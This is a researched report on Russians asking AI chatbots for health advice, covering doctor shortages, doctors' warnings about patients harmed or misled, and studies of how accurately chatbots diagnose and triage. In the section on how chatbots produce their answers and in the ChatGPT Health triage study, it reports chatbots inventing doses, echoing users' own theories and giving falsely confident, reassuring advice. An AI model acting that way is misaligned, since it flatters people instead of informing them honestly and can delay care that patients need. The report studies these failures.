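With so few GPs, though, it is hard to believe that every clinic keeps to these limits. In December 2024 a resident of the Nizhny Novgorod region told Putin that it was impossible to get an elderly father an appointment with a cardiologist. Putin acknowledged that the main staffing problem was in primary care and called on local authorities to spread the work among doctors, as Tatyana Aksyutina (2024) reported in *Healthcare personnel increase for first time in many years*. One complaint can't show how common such cases are, and clinics' records may understate the problem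 if they leave out people who found no free slot and gave up.

### Cities and the countryside

The shortage of doctors is worst in remote regions and small towns, according to *The crisis affecting Russia's public services* (2024), by OSW, a research centre in Warsaw. In June 2026 the deputy prime minister Tatyana Golikova said that Russia needed to create conditions that would bring doctors to small towns, RIA Novosti reported. The state has tried to attract them since 2012 with a programme called Zemsky Doctor.

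Izvestia, however, found the largest shortages in Moscow and the Sverdlovsk region, which includes Yekaterinburg, one of Russia's biggest cities. Both findings can be true, because Moscow has about 13 million people and even a mild shortage there leaves thousands of posts empty, while a village that is short just one doctor may have none. Sheiman also writes that the shortage now affects big cities, but less than other places.

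The supply of doctors also varies among remote regions. OSW lists Chukotka and Yamal-Nenets, two thinly populated Arctic regions, among the ten with the most doctors per head. Doctors there earn an average of more than 200,000 roubles a month, twice the national average. But a doctor in the regional capital is of limited use to someone who lives hundreds of kilometres away.

In many villages the nearest care is a small station run by a paramedic. The rules require at least three staff positions per station. Sheiman cites an inspection in the Volgograd region which found that eight of nine stations had a single paramedic, who also worked as the cleaner.

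Three of the five regions with the largest cuts to their health budgets reduced funding for modernising primary care, Russian Life (2026) reports. In the Kemerovo region, spending on new primary care buildings fell by about 440 million roubles. Sheiman argues that Russia already builds more clinics than it can staff and might do better to spend the money on pay. The cuts may therefore do less harm than they seem to, but patients gain only if the regions move the money to salaries.

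### Habit

Russians looked up their symptoms and treated themselves well before they could ask a language model. In a 2022 VTsIOM poll that Rezaev and colleagues cite, a third of respondents said they saw a doctor only as a last resort, and a fifth said they didn't go at all. In 2017, VTsIOM found that two in five users of social networks were interested in online groups about health.

The St Petersburg doctors also said that their patients usually used a search engine before an appointment. The patients often diagnosed themselves, and less often treated themselves. A dermatologist said that most of the diagnoses her patients brought were correct, although her colleagues disliked the practice. She still told patients to leave the treatment to a doctor. Skin diseases may be unusually easy to match with pictures online, and she could judge only the patients who came to her.

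People also take health advice from sources they haven't checked. *(Un)healthy Blogging*, a survey VTsIOM published on 24 August 2026, found that 29% of internet users followed at least one blogger who covers medicine, prevention or healthy living. The share was 53% in the youngest group, which VTsIOM calls the digital generation.

Among followers of medical bloggers, 90% said it was important for the blogger to have medical training, but only 29% had checked. Another 37% had thought about checking but hadn't, and 33% had never thought of it. That works out to about 20% of all internet users who follow medical bloggers and have never checked their training.

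The gap between the 90% and the 29% suggests that people can value qualifications and still rely on a source that looks competent, although many of the bloggers may be doctors, and people who follow a blogger don't necessarily act on the advice. People may trust a chatbot's fluent answers for the same reason. A chatbot also answers the user's own question, whereas a blogger addresses a general audience, so people may find the chatbot's advice easier to act on.

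VTsIOM lists chatbots as a source of health information alongside search engines, forums and social networks. It says people use online advice both to prepare for a doctor's visit and to plan their own treatment, and that self-medication has long been a popular way for Russians to deal with illness.

### Trust and embarrassment

Distrust of doctors does not seem widespread enough to be the main reason people turn to chatbots. In another VTsIOM poll from 2022, which Rezaev and colleagues also cite, fewer than a quarter of Russians expressed distrust. About 53% avoided doctors or saw one only as a last resort, so even if that group included everyone who distrusted doctors, at least 28% of Russians were avoiding doctors without distrusting them. This estimate is rough because it combines two polls, and some of the people who never went may have been healthy.

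Russians didn't start out with much trust in AI, either. In 2021, 94% of respondents told VTsIOM that AI could suggest options but a human should make the decision. Kubiki later found more trust in AI, but it asked a different question and had a much weaker sample.

People who trust doctors in general may still distrust the one treating them. A cardiologist told the researchers that patients began searching online as soon as a doctor prescribed something, especially after a first meeting. They then read reviews, found someone the treatment hadn't helped and began to expect the same result. These patients want a second opinion, and a chatbot is the cheapest way to get one. Some of Kubiki's respondents said they would go to another specialist if the chatbot disagreed with their doctor.

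There is much less evidence about embarrassment, though it might lead someone to type a question about impotence or heavy drinking rather than ask a doctor. The St Petersburg interviewees included a urologist, a dermatologist and the addiction psychiatrist, whose patients have more reason than most to feel ashamed, but none of the published quotations mentions shame. Interviewing doctors is a poor way to study it, because the most embarrassed patients never see one. Researchers would have to ask the patients, preferably in an anonymous questionnaire.

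### Search engines and medical AI

In an article in Sociological Review, an HSE journal, Rezaev, Tregubova and Ivanova examine whether technology is weakening doctors' monopoly on diagnosis and treatment. They conclude that publicly available tools such as search engines and phone apps are changing medical expertise in Russia more than specialised medical AI is.

The researchers compared four kinds of technology: professional websites for doctors, AI that helps doctors make a diagnosis, wearable devices for patients, and the search engines and health sites that patients use. The interviews covered all four. The researchers also used a representative survey of doctors by the research company Ipsos for the professional websites, and reviewed scientific publications on diagnostic AI and wearables.

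Of the four technologies, only search engines threatened doctors' monopoly on diagnosis and treatment, because they let patients assemble a diagnosis and a treatment plan of their own. Professional websites strengthened doctors' position, and 90% of doctors used the internet for their work in 2021, up from 68% in 2013. The paper describes diagnostic AI as something like a junior colleague, whose suggestions a doctor can accept or reject, but a radiologist compared it to the "phone a friend" hint on a quiz show, and a tuberculosis specialist called it a toy for now. Doctors estimated that 5% to 7% of their patients had wearables, and considered the readings too inaccurate to challenge their judgement.

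The article explains this with a distinction from the American sociologist Paul Starr. Doctors have cultural authority when people accept medical claims as true, and social authority when people do what a doctor tells them. Doctors can have one without the other. One elderly patient refused a drug because of something she had read in a book by a television doctor. Other people believe in medicine but read medical sources and treat themselves instead of going to a doctor. Many people who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis probably belong to this group. They want a medical answer, which helps explain how they can avoid doctors without distrusting them.

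The researchers interviewed thirteen doctors from one large city, which is enough to show a range of behaviour but not how common it is. Only four of the doctors had worked with AI. The researchers interviewed no patients, so they relied on doctors' impressions of what people do at home. The claim about phone apps has less support than the one about search engines, because the devices they studied were wearables, which the doctors did not find threatening.

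The last interviews took place in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the doctors could not have described patients who use it. The article uses "AI for patients" to mean smart watches and fitness trackers. It does discuss chatbots, as a further step in the direction of search engines, because both respond to ordinary language and anyone can use them. On that view, the habit Medvedev described continues one that began with search engines. The article also suggests that people who use such tools well will become more expert, while those who use them badly may lose some of their expertise.

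### Do chatbots draw people away from doctors or fill a gap?

Chatbots may draw people away from care they could have had, or people may turn to them because the doctor is far away or the wait is long. Oseevsky's remark about avoiding appointments supports the first explanation. So does SberZdorovye's report that its users most often want to identify an illness from symptoms, since the state promises a GP within a day at that stage.

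Neither reading fits most minor complaints well, because few people would have gone straight to a doctor anyway. The second reading is more convincing for people who need a specialist or live in a village without a doctor. The first is most plausible for city residents with a GP nearby. It can also apply to people who see a doctor only as a last resort, because a reassuring answer could delay their eventual visit even though they had no appointment to cancel.

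Better data could separate the two readings, because they lead to different predictions:

| Data | If chatbots draw people away | If chatbots fill a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions to AI in areas with long and short waits, among similar people | Similar in both | More where waits are long |
| Use after a clinic hires more doctors | Hardly changes | Falls |
| Cancelled appointments after people consult a chatbot | Rise, even where waits are short | Rise little, if at all |
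| Visits by people who receive access to a chatbot | Fall where doctors are available | Stay about the same |

The easiest comparison, between areas, is also the easiest to misread, because villages have older residents and poorer internet connections, which could hide a greater need for chatbots. Total clinic visits wouldn't help much either. Where doctors are scarce, another patient soon takes any free slot, so the total can stay the same while some people stop coming.

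A regional health authority could get the clearest answer by offering a medical chatbot to randomly chosen patients and comparing their doctor visits over the following year with everyone else's, separately for places with short and long waits. It would also need to record what illnesses the patients turned out to have, because a fall in visits could include people with colds, who free appointments for others by staying at home, but also someone whose back pain comes from cancer.

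## What dangers have Russian doctors described?

Russian doctors have warned that people who rely on a chatbot may refuse treatment they need, go to a doctor too late, take the wrong medicine, worry about diseases they don't have or book an appointment with the wrong specialist. News sites published these warnings from May to November 2026. Few of the doctors described a particular patient, and none of the Russian cases below ends in a confirmed injury.

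### Refusing an operation

Vesti reported the most serious case, from Altai Krai, on the morning of Medvedev's meeting. Igor Vikhlyanov, the region's chief oncologist, said that a woman who was due to have an organ with a malignant tumour removed talked to a neural network and then refused the operation. He blamed excessive hope in the opinion of AI, which he said doesn't care what happens to the patient. She left, and he didn't know what would happen to her.

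When surgeons offer to remove a tumour, the operation is often the patient's best chance of a cure, and that chance can shrink over months of waiting, so the woman may have made a fatal decision. But Vesti doesn't name the chatbot or the organ, or report what she asked or what it answered. The chatbot may have wrongly told her that she could do without surgery. It may have frightened her with an accurate list of the operation's possible complications, or she may have asked it for alternatives after she had already decided to refuse. If the answer was accurate but frightening, a model with better medical training could have had the same effect.

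She might also have refused without a chatbot. Patients turned down cancer surgery long before 2022 because they feared the operation or believed in a folk remedy. Russian patients who decline an operation sign a written refusal, so the region's cancer service could count refusals each year to see whether they have become more common, but Vesti reported no such figures.

### Delaying care

Some people may put off seeing a doctor because a chatbot has reassured them. Dr Semyon Orlov warned in June that AI could mistake a heart attack for gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, according to Svyatoslav Firsov's *Doctor Explains Why Self-Treatment with AI Can Be Deadly* (2026), on the news site FederalPress. The television network RT reported the same day that he was worried patients with serious symptoms could be falsely reassured and lose time.

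The mistake he described is plausible because a heart attack, like gastritis, can cause nausea and pain in the upper abdomen. Doctors tell the two apart with an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A chatbot usually has only the patient's description. It can still give safe advice by telling anyone with such pain to call an ambulance. The danger depends on how often it fails to do that, and measuring this takes experiments.

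Anna Govtva, a general physician at the Krasnogorsk hospital near Moscow, similarly warned in October that a person wrongly reassured by AI might postpone an examination they needed, Life.ru reported. She advised people with shortness of breath or a prolonged high temperature to get help immediately and not to consult a chatbot.

Neither doctor described a patient to whom this had happened. Such patients are hard to identify, because many people would have waited anyway.

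### Taking medicines without a doctor

The most detailed Russian case concerns a seven-year-old with enuresis, or involuntary urination, usually during sleep. Mikhail Nikitsky, a children's surgeon and urologist, described it in *Why It Is Dangerous to Trust AI When Choosing Treatment* (2026), on the regional site Pskov News Feed. The child's mother had read about the problem online and asked an AI program, and she came to the appointment sure of which medicines the child should take.

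Nikitsky said the AI's plan was for a different condition, in which the bladder contracts too weakly and can hold large amounts of urine. Drugs for that condition presumably strengthen bladder contractions, which could make things worse for a child whose bladder already empties at the wrong time. He warned that the medicines could have seriously impaired the child's bladder function.

The mother apparently hadn't started giving the drugs, since he spoke of what would have happened if she had. She had consulted the chatbot before a visit, not in place of one, and the mistake came to light at the visit. The report doesn't name the chatbot or the medicines. It also doesn't quote what she typed, so the error may have begun with her description. If she wrote only that the child had trouble urinating, the chatbot could have given a reasonable answer about the wrong disorder.

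Nikitsky founded a chain of private clinics, which earns money when parents book appointments, but he said he had nothing against parents using AI to understand medical terms, find more information or work out what to ask a doctor. He objected to letting it decide a child's diagnosis and choose prescription drugs.

Govtva singled out antibiotics and hormones as medicines that people shouldn't choose with a chatbot, according to RT's *Dr Govtva Warns of the Danger of Self-Diagnosis with AI* (2026). Both are easy to get wrong at home. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, and the right one depends on the bacterium. Doctors often set hormone doses using repeated blood tests. Orlov said AI might recommend a deadly combination of drugs. This is most likely if the user doesn't mention a medicine they already take.

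Kirill Rodin, a pollster at VTsIOM, not a doctor, also warned in September that growing trust in AI could lead people to take medicines on its advice, Argumenty i Fakty reported. Like Orlov, he was predicting a danger. These warnings are less about people who stop taking a prescribed drug, although some of Kubiki's respondents were prepared to do so.

### The bromide poisoning

A case from the United States is much better documented. A 60-year-old man came to a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His doctors diagnosed bromism, or poisoning by bromide, once a common ingredient of sedatives. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. He told the doctors that he wanted to remove chloride from his diet and had made the switch after consulting ChatGPT. They published the case in *Annals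 of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in 2025. *ChatGPT Diagnoses Better than Doctors*, a news item from the Ukrainian site 112.ua based on a Vox article, also mentions it.

A laboratory test confirmed the poisoning, and the man recovered with treatment. But the doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't find out what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The man may have read an answer about cleaning products, where bromide can be a sensible substitute, and applied it to food.

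The case shows that someone can be badly poisoned after acting on what they understood a chatbot to mean. It is weak evidence of how newer models would answer, since OpenAI released ChatGPT 3.5 in 2022.

112.ua also retells a case in which ChatGPT helped. A German artist who liked to paint outdoors went to hospital after an insect bite, with symptoms doctors couldn't explain. After a month of unsuccessful treatment, the artist began entering the medical details into ChatGPT, which eventually suggested tularemia, a rare bacterial infection also known as rabbit fever. The suggestion was correct, and a medical journal later published the case. It is as good evidence that chatbots can help people as the bromide case is that they can cause harm.

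### Anxiety and the wrong specialist

Govtva said patients now more often bring printouts or screenshots of a neural network's conclusions about their symptoms. She said these often create false expectations or make patients anxious about diseases they are unlikely to have, though they sometimes help patients organise their complaints. She also thought AI could help people list questions before a visit.

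A chatbot can cause this anxiety without saying anything false. A correct list of the causes of headache includes brain tumours, but very few people with a headache have one. A doctor knows this from training and experience. A worried reader may remember only the worst item on the list.

Laboratory results can produce the same effect. BFM.ru's *Russians Increasingly Ask AI to Interpret Their Test Results* (2026) reports growing interest in having AI explain them, especially those for vitamin D, thyroid hormones and ferritin, a protein that indicates how much iron the body has stored. Laboratories commonly set the normal range for a test to cover 95% of healthy people, so the other 5% get an "abnormal" result although nothing is wrong with them. If a healthy person takes 20 such tests with independent results, the chance that at least one falls outside the range is about 64%. Someone who uploads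 a long list of results will therefore often have an abnormal one to ask about, even if they are healthy.

Lyubov Stankevich, a director at the laboratory company LabQuest, told Lenta.ru in August that processing medical data quickly isn't the same as making the right clinical decision. RT reported her as saying that AI interprets tests without taking the physical examination into account. A slightly low ferritin level may mean little in one patient but be a reason to search for internal bleeding in another who looks pale and has been losing weight.

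Evgeny Timoshensky, head of an ear, nose and throat centre in Altai Krai, said in the Vesti report that patients arrive with "ready-made diagnoses" and often come to the wrong doctor. He gave the example of tonsillitis, which ear, nose and throat doctors haven't been supposed to treat since 1974. GPs normally treat it in Russia.

This is weak evidence against chatbots. A person with a sore throat might go to a throat specialist without asking anyone, and the rule Timoshensky cited is half a century old, so patients were probably making this mistake long before chatbots existed. He didn't say how many of these patients had used AI, which chatbot they had asked or whether it had recommended his specialty. In some cases it may have, because throat specialists treat tonsillitis in other countries, and a model trained on texts from around the world could easily miss the Russian rule. The mistake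 is minor for the patient, who has to make another appointment, but it matters more to the clinic because it lengthens the queue for specialists.

Lolita Pak, deputy director of a children's research institute, also described a recent patient there whose father had made the diagnosis with AI, according to Anastasia Nikonorova's *"Dad Made the Diagnosis with AI"* (2026), on Life.ru. Pak didn't say what the diagnosis was or whether it was correct. She added that parents used to do the same thing with material from the internet, and that doctors had to explain to them that such conclusions could be wrong.

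### How often does this happen?

The doctors' stories show that harm is possible, but not how often it happens. The August survey suggests that 24 million Russian adults ask AI about their health in a year. If one in 100,000 of them came to serious harm, there would be 240 victims, enough for a new story almost every working day. If one in 1,000 did, there would be 24,000. News coverage could look the same in both cases, because journalists hear about only a few of the patients and don't report on all of those.

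Doctors also see an unrepresentative group of users. They never hear about people who stay at home because a chatbot has correctly reassured them, so AI looks more dangerous than it is. Nikitsky also doesn't see parents who buy the medicines a chatbot suggests and never consult a specialist, and their absence makes AI look safer.

A reader who counts articles could also easily overestimate how many doctors have come across the problem, because news sites often reprint one another's interviews. Govtva spoke to the Public News Service, a news agency, and both RT and Life.ru then reported her comments. Pak's comments came from 360.ru, and Nikitsky's from RuNews24.ru.

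### Doctors use AI too

Many Russian doctors use AI themselves. In a survey by the professional community Vrachi RF ("Doctors of the Russian Federation"), about 41% said they used it regularly at work, according to Sergei Popov's *A Third of Russian Doctors Use Neural Networks at Work* (2026), on Vesti. The answers break down as follows:

- 16% used it every day or almost every day;
- about 14% used it several times a week;
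- just over 11% used it several times a month or for particular tasks;
- about 28% didn't use it but might;
- about 6% had tried it and given up;
- 25% didn't use it and didn't plan to.

The "third" in the headline may refer to the first two groups, which add up to 30%. The 41% counted as "regular" users include doctors who use AI only a few times a month. Vesti doesn't give the sample size or explain how Vrachi RF chose the respondents. *The Limits of Applicability Have Become Clear* (Yana Larina and Evgenia Sushkova, RT, July 2026) cites surveys from recent years to put the share of regular users at more than half of doctors in both Russia and the United States. The true share in Russia is uncertain, but doctors' use of AI is clearly no longer unusual.

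93% of the doctors said they rechecked most of AI's answers, and only 6% trusted it completely. The 93% presumably refers to doctors who have used AI, since a quarter of the respondents don't use it and don't intend to. The figure may also be too high, because few doctors would want to admit that they didn't check. Even so, patients seem less careful, judging by Talker Research's survey of Americans, many of whom checked AI's answers less than half the time.

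Lack of trust was also the most common obstacle to using AI at work, named by 30%. Another 28% mentioned technical problems, including the need for a VPN to reach services unavailable in Russia. Some doctors are therefore probably using foreign models, which Oseevsky worried about ordinary people doing.

In a November interview with Vesti, health minister Mikhail Murashko said that doctors systematically recheck the AI systems used in medicine, and that if a system's reliability slips, it is blocked through Roszdravnadzor, the state health regulator. He said this had already happened, RT reported. Asked about patients' attitudes to AI in medicine, he said that caution was normal and that the doctor makes the final decision, according to Vesti. Both answers concerned AI in health care, not people who ask a chatbot at home, where no doctor compares its answer with the eventual diagnosis.

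### Why a doctor's check is different

Lilia Kilyachkova's *Diagnosed Yourself on Google? Get Treated on Yandex* (2026), a Channel Five report on a warning by Dr Andrei Prodeus, advises people to be critical of the medical answers they find online. This is sensible but hard to do without medical knowledge. Harvard Health's *AI in healthcare* points out that chatbots have limitations, particularly when patients rather than doctors use them.

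The mother in Nikitsky's case could have checked the chatbot's plan carefully and still missed the mistake. She could have confirmed that the medicines existed, that doctors prescribed them for bladder problems and that the dose suited a seven-year-old, without learning whether her child had the disorder they treat. To find that out, a urologist asks how the problem developed and may order tests, such as an ultrasound scan to see how much urine stays in the bladder. Another website can't supply that information, and asking the chatbot again doesn't help much because it will be working from the same description.

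Doctors also tend to ask AI narrower questions than patients do. Konstantin Krupin, a forensic medicine specialist at Pirogov University in Moscow, told RT that AI tools for examining tissue learn to recognise a short list of diseases, and that doctors use them to look for particular changes. Before a pathologist uses such a tool to check a sample for cancer cells, someone has already examined the patient and decided to look for cancer. A patient who asks a chatbot why their stomach hurts leaves that earlier step to the chatbot too.

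Doctors can check badly, especially at the end of a long day, and the 93% figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch. But patients can still have a doctor check a chatbot's answer by taking it to an appointment, as Govtva's patients do with their printouts. She said the danger begins when people use AI's conclusions instead of a doctor's examination and prescription.

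## How good is the advice when an ordinary person asks?

When a chatbot gets a full account of someone's symptoms, its list of possible illnesses usually includes the right one. Ordinary people often leave out details, and they can miss the right answer even when the chatbot gives it. Chatbots that interview the user first do better than those that let the user decide what to mention. The evidence on judging urgency is mixed, and there is very little on Alice or GigaChat.

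### From a typed complaint to a list of diseases

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has had a burning pain in his stomach for two weeks and asks what it is. The software splits his message into words and word fragments, turns each into a long row of numbers, and places them after the company's standing instructions and anything he wrote earlier. The model recalculates these numbers many times based on the surrounding words, so "burning" gets different numbers next to "stomach" than next to "house". It then gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one of the more likely ones.

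Medical texts often mention reflux, gastritis and ulcers close to descriptions like his, so the model gives those names high probabilities. Training may also leave it with a rough equivalent of disease statistics, though it doesn't look the symptom up in a table or count how many 58-year-old men with this pain turn out to have an ulcer. *SymptomAI*, a Google study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a model can learn how common illnesses are and predict the most probable one for a set of symptoms. Many chatbots also search the web or write out intermediate reasoning, which gives the model more text to work from.

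The man's message lacks important information. He may take ibuprofen every day for his knees, which can cause ulcers, or have black stools, a sign of bleeding, and not connect either with his stomach. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap", because the failure begins before the patient has formed a question. The history matters a great deal. In a 1975 British study that the paper cites, it gave doctors the diagnosis for 66 of 80 outpatients. The other 14 needed an examination or tests, which a chatbot can't carry out.

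A chatbot can also invent facts. The model produces a plausible next word whether or not its training covered the subject, so a made-up dose can look like a real one. The model can also go along with the user's own theory. If the man adds that his wife thinks it is only gastritis, the model bases its answer on her opinion as well as his symptoms. Training on people's ratings may make this worse, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

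The chatbot's stated confidence does little to help users spot these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots how urgently people in psychiatric difficulty needed care and how confident the chatbots were in their answers. About 96% of the 1,665 confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies in which the chatbot underestimated the urgency.

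### Why most warnings about a rare disease are false alarms

Even a chatbot that recognises a rare disease well will mostly flag people who don't have it. The numbers in this example are invented. One in 1,000 people who ask about a symptom has a particular disease, and the chatbot flags it as a likely cause for 95% of the people who have it and 10% of those who don't. Out of 100,000 people, the results are:

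| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,990 | 10,085 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 89,910 | 89,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,085 people flagged, or 0.94%, have the disease. The chatbot flags almost everyone who is ill, but there are so many healthy people that the tenth it wrongly flags far outnumber the patients.

The warning is still informative, because a person who gets one is about nine times as likely to be ill as the average person tested (0.94% rather than 0.1%). That may justify a cheap blood test, but not serious worry. Only about one in 18,000 people who get no warning is ill.

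If better follow-up questions cut the false alarms from 10% to 1% of healthy people, nearly 9% of those flagged would have the disease. How common the disease is among the people asking matters even more. If one in ten of them had it, as might happen among patients whom a GP has already referred to a specialist, just over half of those flagged would have the disease, even with false alarms at 10%. An answer that is reasonable in a specialist's clinic can therefore badly mislead someone asking at home.

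### Scoring answers by doctors' criteria

Researchers often measure the quality of a chatbot's medical answers with HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model must answer the user's last message in each. Doctors wrote a list of criteria for every conversation. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and another language model judges whether the answer meets it.

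For an invented question about chest pain, the doctors might give 10 points for advising an ambulance, 6 for asking whether the pain spreads to the arm and 4 for plain language, and take away 8 for suggesting that the person wait until morning. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language, but adds that waiting until morning would also be fine, gets 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The model's overall result is its average score across conversations.

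*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these criteria to the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The 3,474 summaries had 41,180 criteria in total, and about 30% of those described something to avoid. The study also checked the grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, against doctors' judgements, and it scored 0.71 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare models over thousands of answers, but any single score may be wrong.

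On HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations, GPT-5 scored 0.40 to 0.46, Grok 3 scored 0.23, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.19, according to *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026). DR. INFO, the product the paper studies, looks up medical literature before answering and scored 0.68. A safe answer loses points if it leaves out something HealthBench's doctors wanted, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 54% of the answers were wrong.

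A test in the journal BMJ Open found half of chatbots' answers problematic. BB.LV's *Chatbots Turned Out to Be Incompetent in Medical Literacy* (2026) reports that 30% were moderately problematic and 20% seriously so, and that Gemini did best and Grok worst in a group that also included DeepSeek and ChatGPT. El.kz's *ChatGPT, Gemini, and other AI bots give bad medical tips*, apparently about the same study, explains that the questions drew on familiar misinformation and covered subjects such as vaccines, stem cells and athletic performance. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot goes wrong about a sore throat.

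In HealthBench, the user's messages are written in advance. A model can earn a point for asking a good question, but it never gets a reply, and nobody has to act on its answer.

### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, tested how well ordinary people assess medical problems with an AI model's help. It appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026, after a first version in 2025. The study used ten written scenarios, each describing someone with a medical problem. Its 1,298 participants had to say what the problem might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

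Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in at most 44.2%, again no better than the control group.

Participants did not always give the chatbot all the relevant information from their scenarios. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains after takeaway meals but not exactly where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. Breda and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to incomplete or garbled descriptions like this.

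That explains only about half of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o still mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, so accuracy fell by roughly 30 points while people were describing the problem. It fell by about another 30 between the chatbot's answer and the participant's final choice. A chatbot often gives several possibilities, and someone without medical training has little basis for choosing among them.

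The user's medical knowledge seems to make a big difference. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students had studied medicine for about four years, so they could probably recognise a good suggestion.

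The Oxford participants weren't ill. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts and can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type much. The models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The experiment is still the best evidence that a model's score when tested alone can't be taken as the result its users will get, and newer models don't automatically solve that problem.

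### When the chatbot asks the questions

In Google's *SymptomAI* study, 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash from June 2025 to April 2026. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. Two asked the standard questions that doctors learn, such as when the pain started and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions.

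The four versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. The researchers counted a list as accurate if the diagnosis the participant later reported was among its first five entries. The versions that asked standard questions were accurate in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

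The researchers also gave 517 of the conversations to doctors, who wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Other doctors compared the lists without knowing who had written them. They ranked the chatbot's list first more than half the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The chatbot's lists were also more likely to contain the reported diagnosis.

This doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a doctor's appointment. The doctors could only read a conversation the chatbot had led, and couldn't ask questions or examine the patient. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis from a health professional. Some had been diagnosed before they opened the app, and people who have lived with an illness for years may describe it in terms that reveal the diagnosis. The study also measured what was on the list, not what the user took from it, so it addresses only the first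 of the two losses in the Oxford experiment.

A smaller study at a Boston clinic checked the diagnoses more reliably. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients talk to Google's medical chatbot AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the second. Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions worked out each final diagnosis from the patient's records.

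AMIE had ranked the final diagnosis first for 56% of the 98 patients who went to their appointments. The diagnosis was among AMIE's first three for 75% of them and somewhere on its list of up to seven for 90%. Independent doctors rated AMIE's lists about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors. They found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans, but considered the human doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

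A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one, but stepped in three times with a clarification or correction. The clinic had already excluded emergencies. The study left out pregnancy and mental health, and had no control group. The clinic's doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, so it may have influenced some of the diagnoses it was later compared with. This matters most for the 52 patients whose diagnosis no test confirmed. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the study has since appeared in The Lancet.

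These results are much better than older ones. Before language models, online symptom checkers put the right diagnosis first in about a third of evaluations, according to a 2015 review that Breda and colleagues cite. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an early test in which ChatGPT-4.0 received deliberately incomplete complaints. Evaluators judged 31% of its 94 answers correct. The studies used different cases, so part of the improvement may come from easier illnesses or longer lists of possible diagnoses.

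### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

An ill person can wait a day or two for a diagnosis but sometimes needs treatment sooner. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026, and the first independent test came out in February. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) measured the chatbot's triage, meaning its judgement of how urgently a person needs care and where to get it.

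The researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results. They gave each of the 60 descriptions to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of transport, and whether family or friends had played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had already chosen the correct answers.

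ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about clear emergencies. Advising less urgent care than a case requires is called under-triage. For problems that needed only rest at home, the chatbot recommended a doctor's appointment in 65% of answers but never sent the patient to an emergency department. It did best on cases that could wait weeks, with 93% of answers correct.

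The 52% comes from only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In one asthma case it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 answers. Including those would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is the risk for an ordinary user, because neither set of cases matches the mix of emergencies that people actually ask about. The more useful finding is that the chatbot recognised dramatic emergencies but underestimated illnesses that become dangerous as they progress.

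In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two levels, the chatbot's advice changed in 13% of answers when family or friends had played the symptoms down, compared with 3% when they had not. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range the doctors accepted. Reassurance had no significant effect in clear cases.

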